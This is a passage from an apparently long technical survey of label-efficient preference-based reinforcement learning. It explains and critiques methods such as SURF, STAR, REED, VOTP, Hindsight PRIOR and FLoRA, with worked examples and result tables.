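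Later comparisons have been less favourable to pseudo-labels. On the six tasks that Bai and colleagues used to test STAR, SURF averaged 43% of SAC's score and PEBBLE averaged 53%, so pseudo-labels can also reduce performance.

### How a wrong pseudo-label sustains itself

Suppose the reward model gives the worse segment of a pair a 60% chance of winning, and there is no confidence threshold for pseudo-labels. The pseudo-label then treats that segment as certain to win, and training on it widens the predicted gap in returns. The cross-entropy loss pushes on the gap in proportion to 1 − P, where P is the predicted probability of the labelled winner. If each round of training adds exactly 1 − P to the gap, ten rounds raise the predicted probability from 60% to 91% without any label from the teacher.

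Now suppose four nearly identical pairs have the wrong pseudo-label, and the teacher labels a fifth correctly. The total loss is −4 log P − log(1 − P), where P is the model's predicted probability for the wrong winner. This loss is lowest at P = 0.8, so the model keeps predicting the wrong winner despite the teacher's label.

A threshold of 0.99 prevents this. A prediction of 60% gives the pair no pseudo-label. Even if the model were 99.5% sure of the wrong answer, the teacher's label would push the prediction away from that answer with a strength of 0.995, while the four pseudo-labels would push it back with a total strength of only 4 × 0.005 = 0.02. Once the prediction fell below 99%, the pseudo-labels would disappear and the teacher's label would determine the prediction.

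But a threshold doesn't remove confident errors that no label contradicts. High confidence is also easy to reach in long segments. A probability of 0.99 requires a gap in returns of 4.6, which is only 0.09 per step over 50 steps. In the earlier door example, where segments had two steps, model B gave an 88% probability that walking up to the door and stopping would be preferred to standing idle. If each segment repeated its behaviour five times, the gap would grow from 2 to 10 and the probability to 99.995%, so the wrong pseudo-label would pass even the stricter threshold.

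A high threshold also limits how much the model can learn from pseudo-labels. A pair at 99% confidence produces a gradient on the predicted gap one-fiftieth the size of that from an undecided pair. Pseudo-labels still help somewhat because the model predicts the winner from the full segments and must then reproduce that answer on the crops. On Walker-walk, Park and colleagues got similar results with thresholds of 0.97, 0.99 and 0.999, and worse ones with 0.95. Results also declined when they raised the number of unlabelled pairs per labelled pair in each batch from four to seven, probably because the model overfitted to its own pseudo-labels.

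Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati object in *Exploiting Unlabeled Data for Feedback Efficient Human Preference based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) that a hard pseudo-label discards the predicted rewards it was based on. Using the model's own 60% prediction as the label would keep that information and stop the error from growing. But the same model would learn nothing from training on the same pair, because its loss would already be at its minimum.

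Their own method makes the bolder assumption that the teacher would like any trajectory the algorithm has not asked about. It moves the predicted rewards of such a trajectory towards those of segments the teacher preferred and away from those of segments the teacher rejected. It also shapes the reward model's internal representation so that the distance between two states reflects the number of actions needed to get from one to the other. With 1,000 labels on Quadruped-walk, this method roughly matched SAC's return of 980, while PEBBLE reached about 400. With 10,000 labels on Sweep Into, the method succeeded almost every time.

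The assumption is clearly false for much of the agent's early, unskilled behaviour, yet the method beat PEBBLE even without the distance term. A higher return is therefore poor evidence that a method's underlying assumption is true. The pull towards preferred segments may help simply by keeping the predicted rewards of unlabelled behaviour within a familiar range.

### Similar segments that deserve opposite labels

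Cropping relies on the assumption that a small change to a segment doesn't change the teacher's preference. Kang, He and colleagues (2023) give a counterexample in *STRAPPER*. A smooth drive is better than a weaving one, unless the smooth driver hits a pedestrian. Two smooth drives can therefore be almost identical at every step and still deserve opposite labels when compared with the weaving one. They call this the *similarity trap*.

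SURF's crops keep 50 of 60 steps on average, so if the decisive moment is equally likely to fall on any step, one crop in six loses that moment but keeps the label. The model is then trained to rate the smooth drive as worse, although the crop no longer shows why. This risk is small in walking tasks, where every step resembles the next, and larger in tasks where a single moment decides the outcome.

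STRAPPER trains a series of reward models, each learning from the teacher's labels and the previous model's predictions. An early model that hasn't yet learned about pedestrians rates the two smooth drives as equally good. The next model learns to rate them as equal too, and the distinction becomes harder to learn with each round. The proposed remedy, *peer regularisation*, subtracts the loss the model would have if each pair carried the label of another pair chosen at random. Predicting 50% minimises the loss on random labels, so subtracting that loss penalises predictions near 50%.

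Kang and colleagues report that STRAPPER consistently outperformed earlier methods. However, its peer regularisation widens the predicted gap in returns, which STAR's softened labels limit. If the random labels favour either side equally often, the combined loss on a correctly labelled pair is minus half that gap, so a wider gap always lowers the loss. Forcing the model to rank one of the two smooth drives above the other helps only if the ranking is correct, and the unlabelled recordings do not show which ranking is correct.

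### Predicting what happens next

REED makes no guesses about labels. Metcalf and colleagues use the unlabelled steps to train the inner representation of the reward model:

1. One network encodes the state, another encodes the action, and a third combines the two into a single representation.
2. A linear layer predicts the encoding of the next state from this representation. Because the layer is so simple, the representation itself has to contain the information about what happens next.
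3. The algorithm compares the prediction with the encoding of the state that actually followed. It does this for all stored transitions, before each round of queries.
4. Another linear layer turns the representation into a reward, and the algorithm fits this reward to the preference labels.

Two actions with similar outcomes should have similar representations, so a label that raises the predicted reward of one also raises that of the other. With few labels, the predicted rewards also changed less between refits than PEBBLE's did, which gave the policy a steadier target.

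Write ŷ for the predicted encoding of the next state and y for the actual one. The two variants of REED minimise

$$L_{\text{distillation}}=-\cos(\hat y,y),\qquad L_{\text{contrastive}}=-\log\frac{e^{\cos(\hat y,y)/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{\cos(\hat y_k,y)/\tau}},$$

where the cosine measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, the sum runs over predictions for other transitions, and τ is a constant. The distillation loss has a degenerate solution. If the network gives every state the same encoding, the cosine is always 1 and the loss takes its lowest possible value, although the representation is useless. The contrastive loss rules this out. With 100 other transitions in the sum, identical encodings would give a loss of log 100, or 4.6, because the prediction has to match its own next state better than the others do.

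The distillation variant frequently collapsed in this way on the robot-arm tasks when the inputs were measurements such as positions. These measurements change little as the arm moves, and the average cosine similarity between stored observations was 0.9. With camera images the average was 0.7, and the collapse did not occur. Even without a collapse, the reward model can overfit to the prediction task when transitions are repetitive. To avoid this on Sweep Into, Metcalf and colleagues trained the model on prediction only at every fifth reward-model update.

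To check whether any extra training on unlabelled data would have helped as much, Metcalf and colleagues replaced next-state prediction with a task that doesn't involve movement, in which the model learned to give an image and a slightly altered copy of it the same encoding. The table shows the normalised return, averaged over training and ten runs, for reward models that worked from images.

| Task | Labels | PEBBLE | With altered images | REED, distillation | REED, contrastive |
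|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-walk | 50 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| | 1,000 | 0.11 | 0.46 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Quadruped-walk | 50 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| | 1,000 | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Cheetah-run | 50 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| | 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 |

The altered-image control accounts for none of REED's gain on Walker-walk with 50 labels, but for more than half of it on Quadruped-walk and on all three tasks with 1,000 labels. Learning how the robot moves therefore helps beyond learning to interpret the images, most clearly when labels are scarce. The control covers only walking and running, where the reward depends largely on movement. On the arm tasks with measured inputs, a change of network architecture accounted for the gain at 2,500 labels.

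### Holding the policy to familiar actions

A reward model fitted to few labels is often wrong about actions the agent has never tried. Reinforcement learning amplifies these errors because the agent looks for the action with the highest estimated value, which is often one it overvalues. STAR uses the stored experience to restrain the agent. In addition to the softened labels described earlier, it uses a cautious second estimate of each action's value.

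Suppose the stored experience contains two actions for a state, with estimated values of 2 and 4, and a third, untried action has an estimated value of 9. Ordinary learning would use 9 as the value the agent can get. The cautious estimate leaves out the untried action and combines the other two as β log(mean of e^{Q/β}), where Q is an action's estimated value and β is a setting. The result is about 3.4 at β = 1 and 3.05 at β = 10, and can never exceed 4. STAR then penalises the policy for straying from the actions that the cautious estimate favours.

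Bai and colleagues tested the two components separately, with a scripted teacher. They report the return on Cheetah-run and success rates on the arm tasks.

| Task | Labels | Neither | Softened labels only | Cautious values only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah-run | 100 | 492 | 580 | 609 | 714 |
| Window Open | 100 | 10% | 41% | 50% | 65% |
| Sweep Into | 4,000 | 42% | 51% | 60% | 81% |

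Estimating values cautiously helped more than softening the labels on every task. On Cheetah-run, STAR overestimated the value of its policy by 7%, compared with 32% for SURF and 25% for Meta-Reward-Net. Across the six online tasks, STAR averaged 94% of SAC's score, while Meta-Reward-Net, the best earlier method, averaged 70%.

Much of this gain comes from using a faulty reward more carefully, so it might disappear in a relearning test. A new agent without the cautious estimate could exploit any errors left in the reward model.

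### Spreading ten labels over thousands of videos

SURF's pseudo-labels come from the reward model that they then train. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* breaks this loop with a method called VOTP, which takes its pseudo-labels from how the segments look. It works offline:

1. The algorithm renders every segment as a short video. A network trained on videos of everyday human activities turns each video into a vector.
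2. It matches the labelled segments with the unlabelled ones by *optimal transport*. Imagine that each labelled segment holds an equal share of sand, and each unlabelled segment must receive an equal share. The algorithm finds the cheapest way to move the sand, where the cost is the distance between the vectors.
3. It infers a preference for each unlabelled pair from how much sand came from the winners and losers among the labelled segments.
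4. It discards pairs with a weak score and fits the reward model to the rest, along with the teacher's labels.

Suppose the teacher prefers A to B, and C and D are unlabelled. C receives 0.4 from A and 0.1 from B, while D receives 0.1 from A and 0.4 from B. The score for C over D is 0.4 × 0.4 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.15, which is 60% of the highest possible score. If C and D each received equal amounts from A and B, the score would be zero. With more labelled pairs, the algorithm adds up the scores from each pair.

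The tests used ten labelled pairs per task. In total, they used 10,000 pairs for locomotion and 50,000 for robot arms. Most labels came from a scripted teacher. The table gives average scores on four locomotion datasets and four robot-arm datasets. LiRE ranks segments in a list to get more information from each label, and FTB uses a diffusion model to generate improved trajectories.

| Tasks | Ten labels only | SURF | LiRE | FTB | VOTP | Scripted labels for all pairs |
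|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion | 65.3 | 59.5 | 83.2 | 85.4 | 92.8 | 92.4 |
| Robot arm | 31.0 | 51.0 | 64.0 | 48.6 | 67.6 | 80.1 |

On one dataset of a hopping robot, training on the ten labels alone scored 36.5, SURF scored 9.3, and VOTP scored 91.1. According to the VOTP paper, the likely cause of SURF's low score is confirmation bias from wrong pseudo-labels. On the arm tasks, the gap between VOTP and training with scripted labels for every pair suggests that errors in VOTP's own pseudo-labels hurt performance.

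Optimal transport worked better than copying the label of the most similar labelled pair. Raising the score threshold generally helped, but on the hopping robot, setting it too high left too few pairs. A real robot arm trained with VOTP on five labels from a person lifted a toy banana in 8 of 10 attempts, compared with 5 of 10 without pseudo-labels.

VOTP can also fall into the similarity trap. A gripper that closes just beside a handle looks much like one that closes on it, and a network trained on videos of people may not distinguish the two. Because the reward model isn't used in the matching, such an error doesn't grow during training, but it isn't corrected either.

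### Representations learned before any labels

Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, also work offline and go furthest in separating movement from reward. Their method, FB-PbRL, first learns where each way of behaving leads, then uses preferences to pick one. This works because an action's value depends on where the agent will go and what each place is worth. If an action leads to three visits to a place worth 2 and one visit to a place worth −4, its value is 3 × 2 − 4 = 2, leaving discounting aside.

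Before using any labels, the algorithm trains two networks, F and B, whose product F(s, a, z)·B(s′, a′) approximates the expected discounted visits to s′ and a′ after taking action a in state s. The vector z, typically a few hundred numbers, represents a task. For a reward r, z is the average of B(s, a) r(s, a) over the recorded data, and the value of an action is F(s, a, z)·z. The algorithm also trains a policy that takes z as an input, so a new task requires only a new z.

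The algorithm finds z by fitting the Bradley–Terry model to the labels, with z·b in place of a segment's predicted return, where b is the average of B over the segment. If B stays fixed, finding the best z is a convex problem, so a search cannot get stuck in a poor local solution. The method still assumes a reward, a weighted sum of the features in B, although it has no separate reward network. A second stage adjusts F, B and the policy together with z to suit the task.

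The tests covered 16 tasks in four simulated domains, with 2,000 scripted labels each. The recordings came from an agent that had explored without any reward. The table gives average returns, out of a maximum of about 1,000.

| Domain | Best of five earlier methods | FB-PbRL, finding z only | FB-PbRL, full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 313 | 424 | 622 |
| Walker | 254 | 533 | 763 |
| Quadruped | 631 | 663 | 847 |
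| Point mass | 338 | 69 | 571 |

When Yang and colleagues put an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model into the same framework, it scored 537 on Cheetah, 601 on Walker and 714 on Quadruped. So most of the improvement on Cheetah and Walker comes from the pre-trained representation, and less from doing without a reward model. Cutting the number of labels from 2,000 to 200 lowered the Quadruped scores by only about 10%.

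They avoided D4RL, the source of VOTP's locomotion datasets, because offline algorithms can do well on it even with a wrong reward. VOTP's high locomotion scores are therefore weak evidence that it recovered the reward, although the low scores of some other methods show that a bad enough reward still hurts performance.

FB-PbRL failed on one of the four point-mass tasks, in which a small ball must reach a given corner. It scored 6 for the bottom right corner and 598 to 927 for the other three. The recordings seldom show the ball near the bottom right corner, so the representation had little data to learn from there. More informative feedback would probably not have solved this. Five related methods received the true reward for 10,000 recorded steps instead of preferences, and they still scored between 0 and 236 on the same corner.

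## Simulations: priors on which steps earned the preference

A small set of labels doesn't determine how a segment's total reward divides among its steps. Deciding which steps earned the preference is called *credit assignment*. Several methods guide it with a *prior*, an assumption about which steps are likely to matter.

### What poor credit assignment costs

Taranovic and colleagues measured how much performance drops when a policy learns from single-step scores instead of segment totals. Both came from the same kind of model, which scores single actions but was trained on comparisons of 64-step segments. In one version, the policy imitated every action in a recorded segment more strongly the higher the segment's total score. In the other, it imitated each action according to that action's own score. On ten robot-arm tasks with 500 labels, the average success rate was 78% with segment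 totals and 63% or 67% with single-step scores, depending on the type of network. With 50 labels, it was about 51% with segment totals and 42% with single-step scores. The single-step version got sharply worse when the labelled segments grew from one step to about 16, although the amount of training data stayed about the same.

The recordings came from four policies of different skill, so a good segment consisted mostly of good actions. This favours using segment totals, and Taranovic and colleagues acknowledge that their method works less well on segments of mixed quality. The method also leaves the step scores as unreliable as before, so it improves the policy but not the recovered reward.

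A reward model can fit its labels and still predict the rewards of single steps poorly. In *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Gao, Shi and colleagues (2025) plotted predicted rewards within segments of a task in which a robot arm closes a box. A standard reward model gave nearly the same reward to every step, while the true reward varied a lot. They argue that the loss stops pushing two segments apart once the preferred one is ahead, though strictly the push only gets weaker and weaker. In a long segment, a tiny advantage on every step adds up to high confidence, so fitting the labels does little to make the model single out the decisive moment.

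### PRIOR: two guesses about the important steps

PRIOR, the 2022 method of Verma and Metcalf, adds two priors to PEBBLE's reward training. The first, the *reconstruction prior*, comes from a world model, a network that predicts what happens next. This one is a small transformer that predicts the last state of a segment from all the earlier ones. To do so, it combines the earlier states using *attention weights*, which add up to 1 and indicate how much each state contributes to the prediction. The algorithm then pushes the predicted rewards towards the same pattern by minimising

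$$L_r=D_{KL}\big(w\,\|\,\text{softmax}(\hat r)\big),\qquad \text{softmax}(\hat r)_i=\frac{e^{\hat r_i}}{\sum_j e^{\hat r_j}},$$

where w lists the attention weights and D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the loss is zero when the first step's reward is 0.51 above the second's and 0.92 above the third's. The most predictive step therefore gets the highest reward, even in a segment that the teacher rejected.

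The second prior, the *proxy-labelling prior*, uses the teacher's choice. Another network takes both segments as input and predicts the label. The gradient of its output with respect to each step measures how much a small change to that step would alter the prediction. The algorithm makes the values for the losing segment zero or negative, and a second divergence, $L_p$, pulls the rewards of both segments towards the resulting pattern. This helps when a segment wins only because the other one went badly. If a robot stands still in one segment and falls over in the other, the fall should get the blame and standing still little credit.

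The full loss is

$$L=L_{CE}+\lambda_p L_p+\lambda_0 L_r(\sigma^0)+\lambda_1 L_r(\sigma^1),$$

where $L_{CE}$ is the usual cross-entropy loss and the λ coefficients set the strength of the priors.

In another variant, both priors use human-readable statements instead of the agent's raw observations. The grid world has eight such statements, including "at the left edge" and "at the bottom right corner". Verma and Metcalf found that this variant recovered the reward better. But the goal was in the bottom right corner, so one of the eight statements was true only at the goal, while all 36 interior cells had the same description. Some of the improvement may come from this hint about the goal's location.

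### Forty queries against ninety-six

Verma and Metcalf tested PRIOR and PEBBLE on an 8×8 grid with an error-free scripted teacher that preferred segments closer to the goal on average. To succeed, a method had to learn a reward that was negative everywhere and fell with distance from the goal, and a policy that reached the goal. PRIOR succeeded with 40 queries on eight-step segments, while PEBBLE needed 96.

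After 40 queries, PEBBLE's reward already fell with distance from the goal, but it was positive everywhere. The positive values look like the result of the constant shift, which comparisons of equal-length segments cannot determine. The paper does not make this connection, but the shift would explain why both methods found the optimal policy once Verma and Metcalf restricted the rewards to between −1 and 0. It may therefore explain PRIOR's whole advantage in policy at 40 queries.

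PRIOR's own losses do not determine the shift either, because adding a constant to every reward leaves a softmax unchanged. In the example above, rewards of 1, 0.49 and 0.08 fit the attention weights perfectly, and so do 0, −0.51 and −0.92. PRIOR's negative rewards must therefore have another cause, perhaps the network's starting values or the limits of −1 and 1 on its outputs. Verma and Metcalf do not report how many runs they did, so chance may also have contributed.

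The restricted rewards still differed in shape, with a distance from the true reward of 0.54 for PRIOR and 0.82 for PEBBLE. If Verma and Metcalf used the standard formula of Gleave and colleagues, PRIOR's correlation with the true reward was about 0.42, only a moderate recovery, and PEBBLE's was negative.

Both methods failed with segments of three or five steps. Shorter segments should make credit assignment easier, since the credit is divided among fewer steps, so credit assignment cannot have been the only obstacle. In forty queries, the teacher judges only 240 steps with three-step segments, compared with 640 with eight-step segments. Short segments can work with more labels, as Adikari and colleagues found with 300 labels per teacher.

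### Starting from a flat reward

Verma and Kambhampati (2023), in *Data Driven Reward Initialization for Preference based Reinforcement Learning*, found that PEBBLE's results on similar grids depended heavily on the random seed. An untrained reward network gives some cells higher rewards than others by chance, which influences where the agent goes, and the first queries often show two very similar segments. The agent did much better when the initial rewards happened to point towards the goal.

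Their remedy, which needs no labels, is to train the reward model after the exploration phase to give the same value, such as 0.4, to every state the agent has visited. In three runs on a 7×7 grid, this gave better average returns than four other ways of initialising the network. Setting all the network's weights to zero also makes the reward flat, but this performed poorly, probably because such a network can barely learn.

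Unlike PRIOR, this method adds no assumption about which steps matter and only removes an accidental one. But comparisons between trajectories of equal length provide no signal for changing the constant, so in a task that ends at the goal, a negative value would be safer than 0.4.

### Hindsight PRIOR: redistributing the predicted return

Verma and Metcalf revised the idea in 2024 with Hindsight PRIOR, which drops the proxy-labelling network and trains a larger world model on the agent's stored experience. It averages the attention weights over the model's layers and uses them to divide the segment's predicted return among its steps.

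| Step | Predicted reward | Attention weight | Target reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach for the handle | 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 |
| Grip it | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 |
| Pull | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 |

The auxiliary loss is the mean squared difference between the predicted rewards and their targets, here (1.4² + 2.1² + 0.7²)/3 = 2.29. The algorithm multiplies it by a constant and adds it to the cross-entropy loss. The targets also add up to 3, so moving every reward to its target would leave the predicted preference unchanged.

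If the predicted return were −3, the targets would be −0.6, −2.1 and −0.3, and gripping the handle would get most of the penalty. So a high attention weight no longer gives an important mistake a high reward, as it could in the reconstruction prior. However, all the targets within a segment have the same sign. If the robot earns 4 for gripping the handle and loses 1 for knocking over a cup, the return is 3, and the auxiliary loss pulls the reward for knocking over the cup above zero.

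The auxiliary loss can't replace the labels, because it is zero if all the rewards are zero or if they are proportional to the attention weights, even when the constant of proportionality is negative. When Verma and Metcalf made the loss's coefficient very large, the agent learned nothing.

### Gains, ablations and wrong labels

Verma and Metcalf tested the method on six robot-arm tasks from MetaWorld and three locomotion tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, with an error-free scripted teacher and five runs per task. The table shows success rates for the arm tasks and returns for the locomotion tasks, each relative to an agent trained on the true reward and averaged over training.

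| Task | PEBBLE | RUNE | SURF | Meta-Reward-Net | Hindsight PRIOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Window Open | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.55 |
| Door Open | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| Drawer Open | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Sweep Into | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Button Press | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Door Unlock | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| Walker-walk | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
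| Cheetah-run | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| Quadruped-walk | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.65 |

The abstract reports that Hindsight PRIOR recovers 20% more reward on MetaWorld and 15% more on the DeepMind Control Suite, which matches its average relative gain over the four other methods. Over the best of the four on each suite, it gains 18% and 7%. Verma and Metcalf report that all the gains are statistically significant. But if each of the three locomotion tasks in the Control Suite counts as one data point, the gain over PEBBLE has a p-value of about 0.2, so the evidence is much stronger for the arm tasks in MetaWorld.

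They also tested several explanations for the gains:

- Dividing the return equally among the steps did about as well as PEBBLE, or slightly better. Simply smoothing the rewards therefore explains little of the gain.
- Training the reward model's internal representation to reflect how the environment behaves helped a little, but less than Hindsight PRIOR did.
- Adding SURF's pseudo-labels to Hindsight PRIOR brought no real further gain.
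- Segments of 200 steps worked about as well as segments of 50.

On Window Open, Verma and Metcalf also reversed 10%, 20% or 40% of the labels. Hindsight PRIOR did better than PEBBLE at every error rate, and with 20% of its labels wrong it beat PEBBLE with none wrong. This makes sense, because a wrong label doesn't affect the attention weights. But Window Open is also one of the tasks where Hindsight PRIOR led by the most with correct labels, so the advantage may be smaller on other tasks.

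### Learning the weights from labels or from a demonstration

*Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) learns the weights from the preference labels instead of taking them from a world model. It replaces the sum of rewards in the Bradley–Terry model with a weighted sum, $\sum_t w_t\hat r_t$. The reward $\hat r_t$ can depend on everything in the segment up to step $t$, and the weight $w_t$ can depend on the whole segment. In examples from a maze, the weights peaked when the robot turned towards the goal or flipped over.

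However, the policy trains on $\hat r_t$ without the weights. Suppose a step has a weight of 0.01 and its reward is 5 too high. The segment's score is then off by only 0.05, so fitting the labels barely corrects the error, even though the policy receives the full 5 in excess reward.

Kim and colleagues labelled between 100 and 1,000 pairs per dataset themselves. On four maze datasets, Preference Transformer scored 49 on average, compared with 20 for a standard reward model, 24 for a model that used the history without weights, and 59 for the true reward. Preference Transformer also did well with a scripted teacher, which gives every step equal weight. Kim and colleagues think this is because it has access to the history.

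Other researchers have had mixed results with it. Gao and colleagues tested it on eight arm tasks with 100 labels, and its success rate averaged 34%, below the standard reward model's 45%. But Taranovic and colleagues found it the best of the earlier methods they tested, with both 50 and 500 labels. In Yang and colleagues' OPRIDE experiments, it scored 81 on a basketball task, where another offline method scored 12, but 32 on picking objects from a bin, where that method scored 82.

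Gao and colleagues take their weights from a single expert demonstration. The closer a step is to some step of the demonstration, the more weight it gets in the sum. Their method averaged 62% with 100 labels and 69% with 200. It may give too little weight to a decisive mistake that looks unlike anything in the demonstration.

They also put the same weights into Hindsight PRIOR's auxiliary loss. On three tasks with 200 labels, success averaged 36%, compared with 61% for the weighted sum and 32% for the standard model without weights. They suggest that the auxiliary loss conflicts with the preference loss. This was an offline test with weights from a different source, so it doesn't contradict Hindsight PRIOR's own results, but it shows that the benefit of good weights depends on how the method uses them.

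### Are predictive steps the ones people care about?

Hindsight PRIOR assumes that people judge a behaviour by the few moments that sum it up, and that a world model needs the same moments to predict what follows. As evidence, Verma and Metcalf show a jump in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where the model's attention weights picked out the take-off. They report a similar overlap between predictive and task-relevant states in robot-arm tasks.

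Their main experiments can't test whether this matches human judgement, because a scripted teacher chooses the preferences by adding up the true reward of every step. The gains must come from something else, such as an overlap between the predictive steps and the steps with high true reward. This overlap is likely when a robot arm has to move an object, since gripping the object both earns reward and determines what happens next.

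The weights may not need to be precise, either. When Verma and Metcalf rescaled them so that the largest was at most 2.7 times the smallest, the results hardly changed.

The assumption fails when something important leaves no trace in later states. Suppose a delivery robot turns at a junction, swings its arm just past someone's face, and continues down the corridor. A person objects only to the swing.

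| Step | True reward | Attention weight | Target reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn at the junction | 0 | 0.7 | −2.1 |
| Swing the arm past a face | −3 | 0.1 | −0.3 |
| Continue down the corridor | 0 | 0.2 | −0.6 |

The turn determines where the robot ends up, so it gets most of the attention. Even if the predicted return of −3 is correct, the turn receives seven times as much of the penalty as the swing. Labels on segments where the robot turns without swinging its arm would counteract this, but a small set of labels may not include any such segments.

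Verma and Metcalf acknowledge that what the world model attends to may not matter to a given person. The world model trains without a reward, but even training on one does not guarantee that attention follows it. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes agents in a version of Pong that kept attending to a second ball that earned them no reward.

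More recent work looks for evidence in people's behavior. *Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling* (2026) builds on a reward model for text that also receives estimates of how people's eyes move as they read. Because eye-tracking data are expensive, these estimates come from another network, which can be wrong about what people look at. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) uses moments when a person takes over from a robot. It compares the correction with the robot's original plan step by step to find where they differ. It assumes that the person's action is better at each of those steps, but the person may have wanted to change only one.

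## Knowledge from earlier tasks, demonstrations and vision-language models

Most of the methods described so far learn a task's reward only from labels and recordings of that task. A robot that has to open a drawer may already have learned to open a window, or a person may be able to guide it through the movement once. A large model trained on images and text can often recognise an open drawer without any help. Such knowledge can replace some of the labels, but it has its own drawbacks, including assumptions that may not fit the new task.

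### Learning to adapt from earlier tasks

Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, pretrain the reward model on labels from earlier tasks. Simply pooling those labels would cause conflicts. A segment in which the arm pulls a drawer open is good if the task is to open it and bad if the task is to close it, so a model trained on both sets of labels would predict about 50%. Their method instead uses MAML (Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning), which searches for starting parameters ψ from which a little training is enough for any of the earlier tasks:

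1. For each earlier task i with labels $D_i$, the algorithm takes a small training step, which gives the adjusted parameters $\psi_i=\psi-\alpha\nabla L(\psi,D_i)$.
2. It computes the loss $L(\psi_i,D_i)$ of the adjusted model.
3. It changes ψ so as to reduce the sum of these losses over the earlier tasks.

Pretraining therefore minimises the loss after the adjustment. The starting model may well predict 50% for the drawer, as long as a few labels shift its prediction towards opening or closing.

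On a new task, the algorithm collects labels during training, as PEBBLE does. After each batch, it resets the reward model to ψ and adapts it to all the labels collected so far. The results were worse without the reset.

Hejna and Sadigh tested the method on six robot-arm tasks, using a scripted teacher and a twentieth as many labels as PEBBLE's largest budgets. They used 200 labels for closing a window or a door, 500 for unlocking a door or pressing a button, 1,000 for opening a drawer and 2,500 for Sweep Into. On every task except Button Press, the policies did as well as SAC trained on the true reward, while PEBBLE learned nothing useful from so few labels. On three of the tasks, half as many labels gave nearly the same result.

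Together, the six tasks took 4,900 labels instead of 98,000. But pretraining used 6,000 labels for each of 25 variations of ten earlier tasks, a total of 1.5 million, which is 16 times the number saved. A program computed these labels from the known rewards of the earlier tasks, so the method reduces labelling work only for someone who already has those rewards or another automatic source of labels. Hejna and Sadigh suggest producing labels automatically by preferring, on each earlier task, the behaviour of the policy trained for it to the behaviour of policies trained for other tasks. The pretraining labels are also needed only once, however many new tasks follow.

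The saving depends on how similar the new task is to the earlier ones. In a locomotion test, the new task was to make a simulated cheetah run at 1.5 metres per second, and the earlier tasks were ten other speeds between 0.25 and 2.75. About 100 labels were enough, while PEBBLE did much worse with 1,000. The new speed lay between two familiar ones, so the labels were mainly needed to identify the target speed. In theory, four error-free labels are enough to pick one of 11 speeds.

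Hejna and Sadigh expect training from scratch to work better when a task is very unlike the earlier ones. They saw a mild version of this problem when a person gave the labels, with budgets of 36 to 100 labels per task. The pretrained reward encouraged the arm to grasp a door's handle before closing the door, although slamming the arm into the door also works. On a simple reaching task with four labellers, performance began to decline once fewer than 75% of the labels agreed with the true reward.

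### Changing the style of a known task

Sometimes a robot already has a suitable reward model, but a person wants to change one aspect of its behaviour. In *FLoRA*, Marta, Holk and colleagues (2025) give the example of a robot arm that can close a drawer but should do so from the right. They fine-tuned its reward model on 200 labels that favoured the right side. The model then gave high rewards only in a narrow region, and an agent trained on it might push against the table from the right instead of closing the drawer. They call this *catastrophic reward forgetting*. The new labels compare approaches from the left and right, so they do little to preserve the reward for everything else.

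FLoRA freezes the old weights and adds a small correction. If W is the weight matrix of a layer, the adapted layer uses

$$W+BA,$$

where B has only r columns and A only r rows. In a layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs, W has 65,536 weights. With r = 16, A and B have 8,192 between them, and the correction can respond to only 16 combinations of the inputs. B starts at zero, so the reward is unchanged before the first label.

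The table compares FLoRA with ordinary fine-tuning on three tasks. The labels came from a scripted teacher that was wrong about 10% of the time. Marta and colleagues scored each policy by the original reward and by a second reward for the desired style.

| Task | Labels | Original reward, fine-tuning | Original reward, FLoRA | Style reward, fine-tuning | Style reward, FLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
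| Drawer Close | 200 | 2,971 | 3,576 | −18 | −94 |
| | 400 | 3,412 | 4,622 | −11 | −4 |
| Walker | 50 | 328 | 482 | 722 | 633 |
| | 100 | 333 | 686 | 864 | 917 |
| Cheetah | 20 | 210 | 429 | −56 | −92 |
| | 50 | 319 | 450 | −45 | −41 |

FLoRA always preserved more of the original task. With the smaller budgets, it learned less of the new style on these three tasks, but the results varied a lot between runs. On the study's other three tasks, it did better on both measures even with the smaller budget.

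On Drawer Close, the EPIC distance between the adapted and original rewards was 0.22 for FLoRA (a correlation of 0.91) and 0.33 for fine-tuning (a correlation of 0.79). The ideal distance is above zero because the labels were meant to change the reward.

Marta and colleagues also adapted a four-legged robot that follows a person, so that it would stay on one side. The robot completed the task in 65% of trials with FLoRA, 10% with fine-tuning and 75% with SURF. However, it nearly collided with the person in 40% of trials with SURF, compared with 10% with FLoRA. A program gave the labels here too. In all these tests, the 20 to 400 labels were used only to change the robot's style, and learning the original reward required separate labels beforehand.

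### One reward model for many robots

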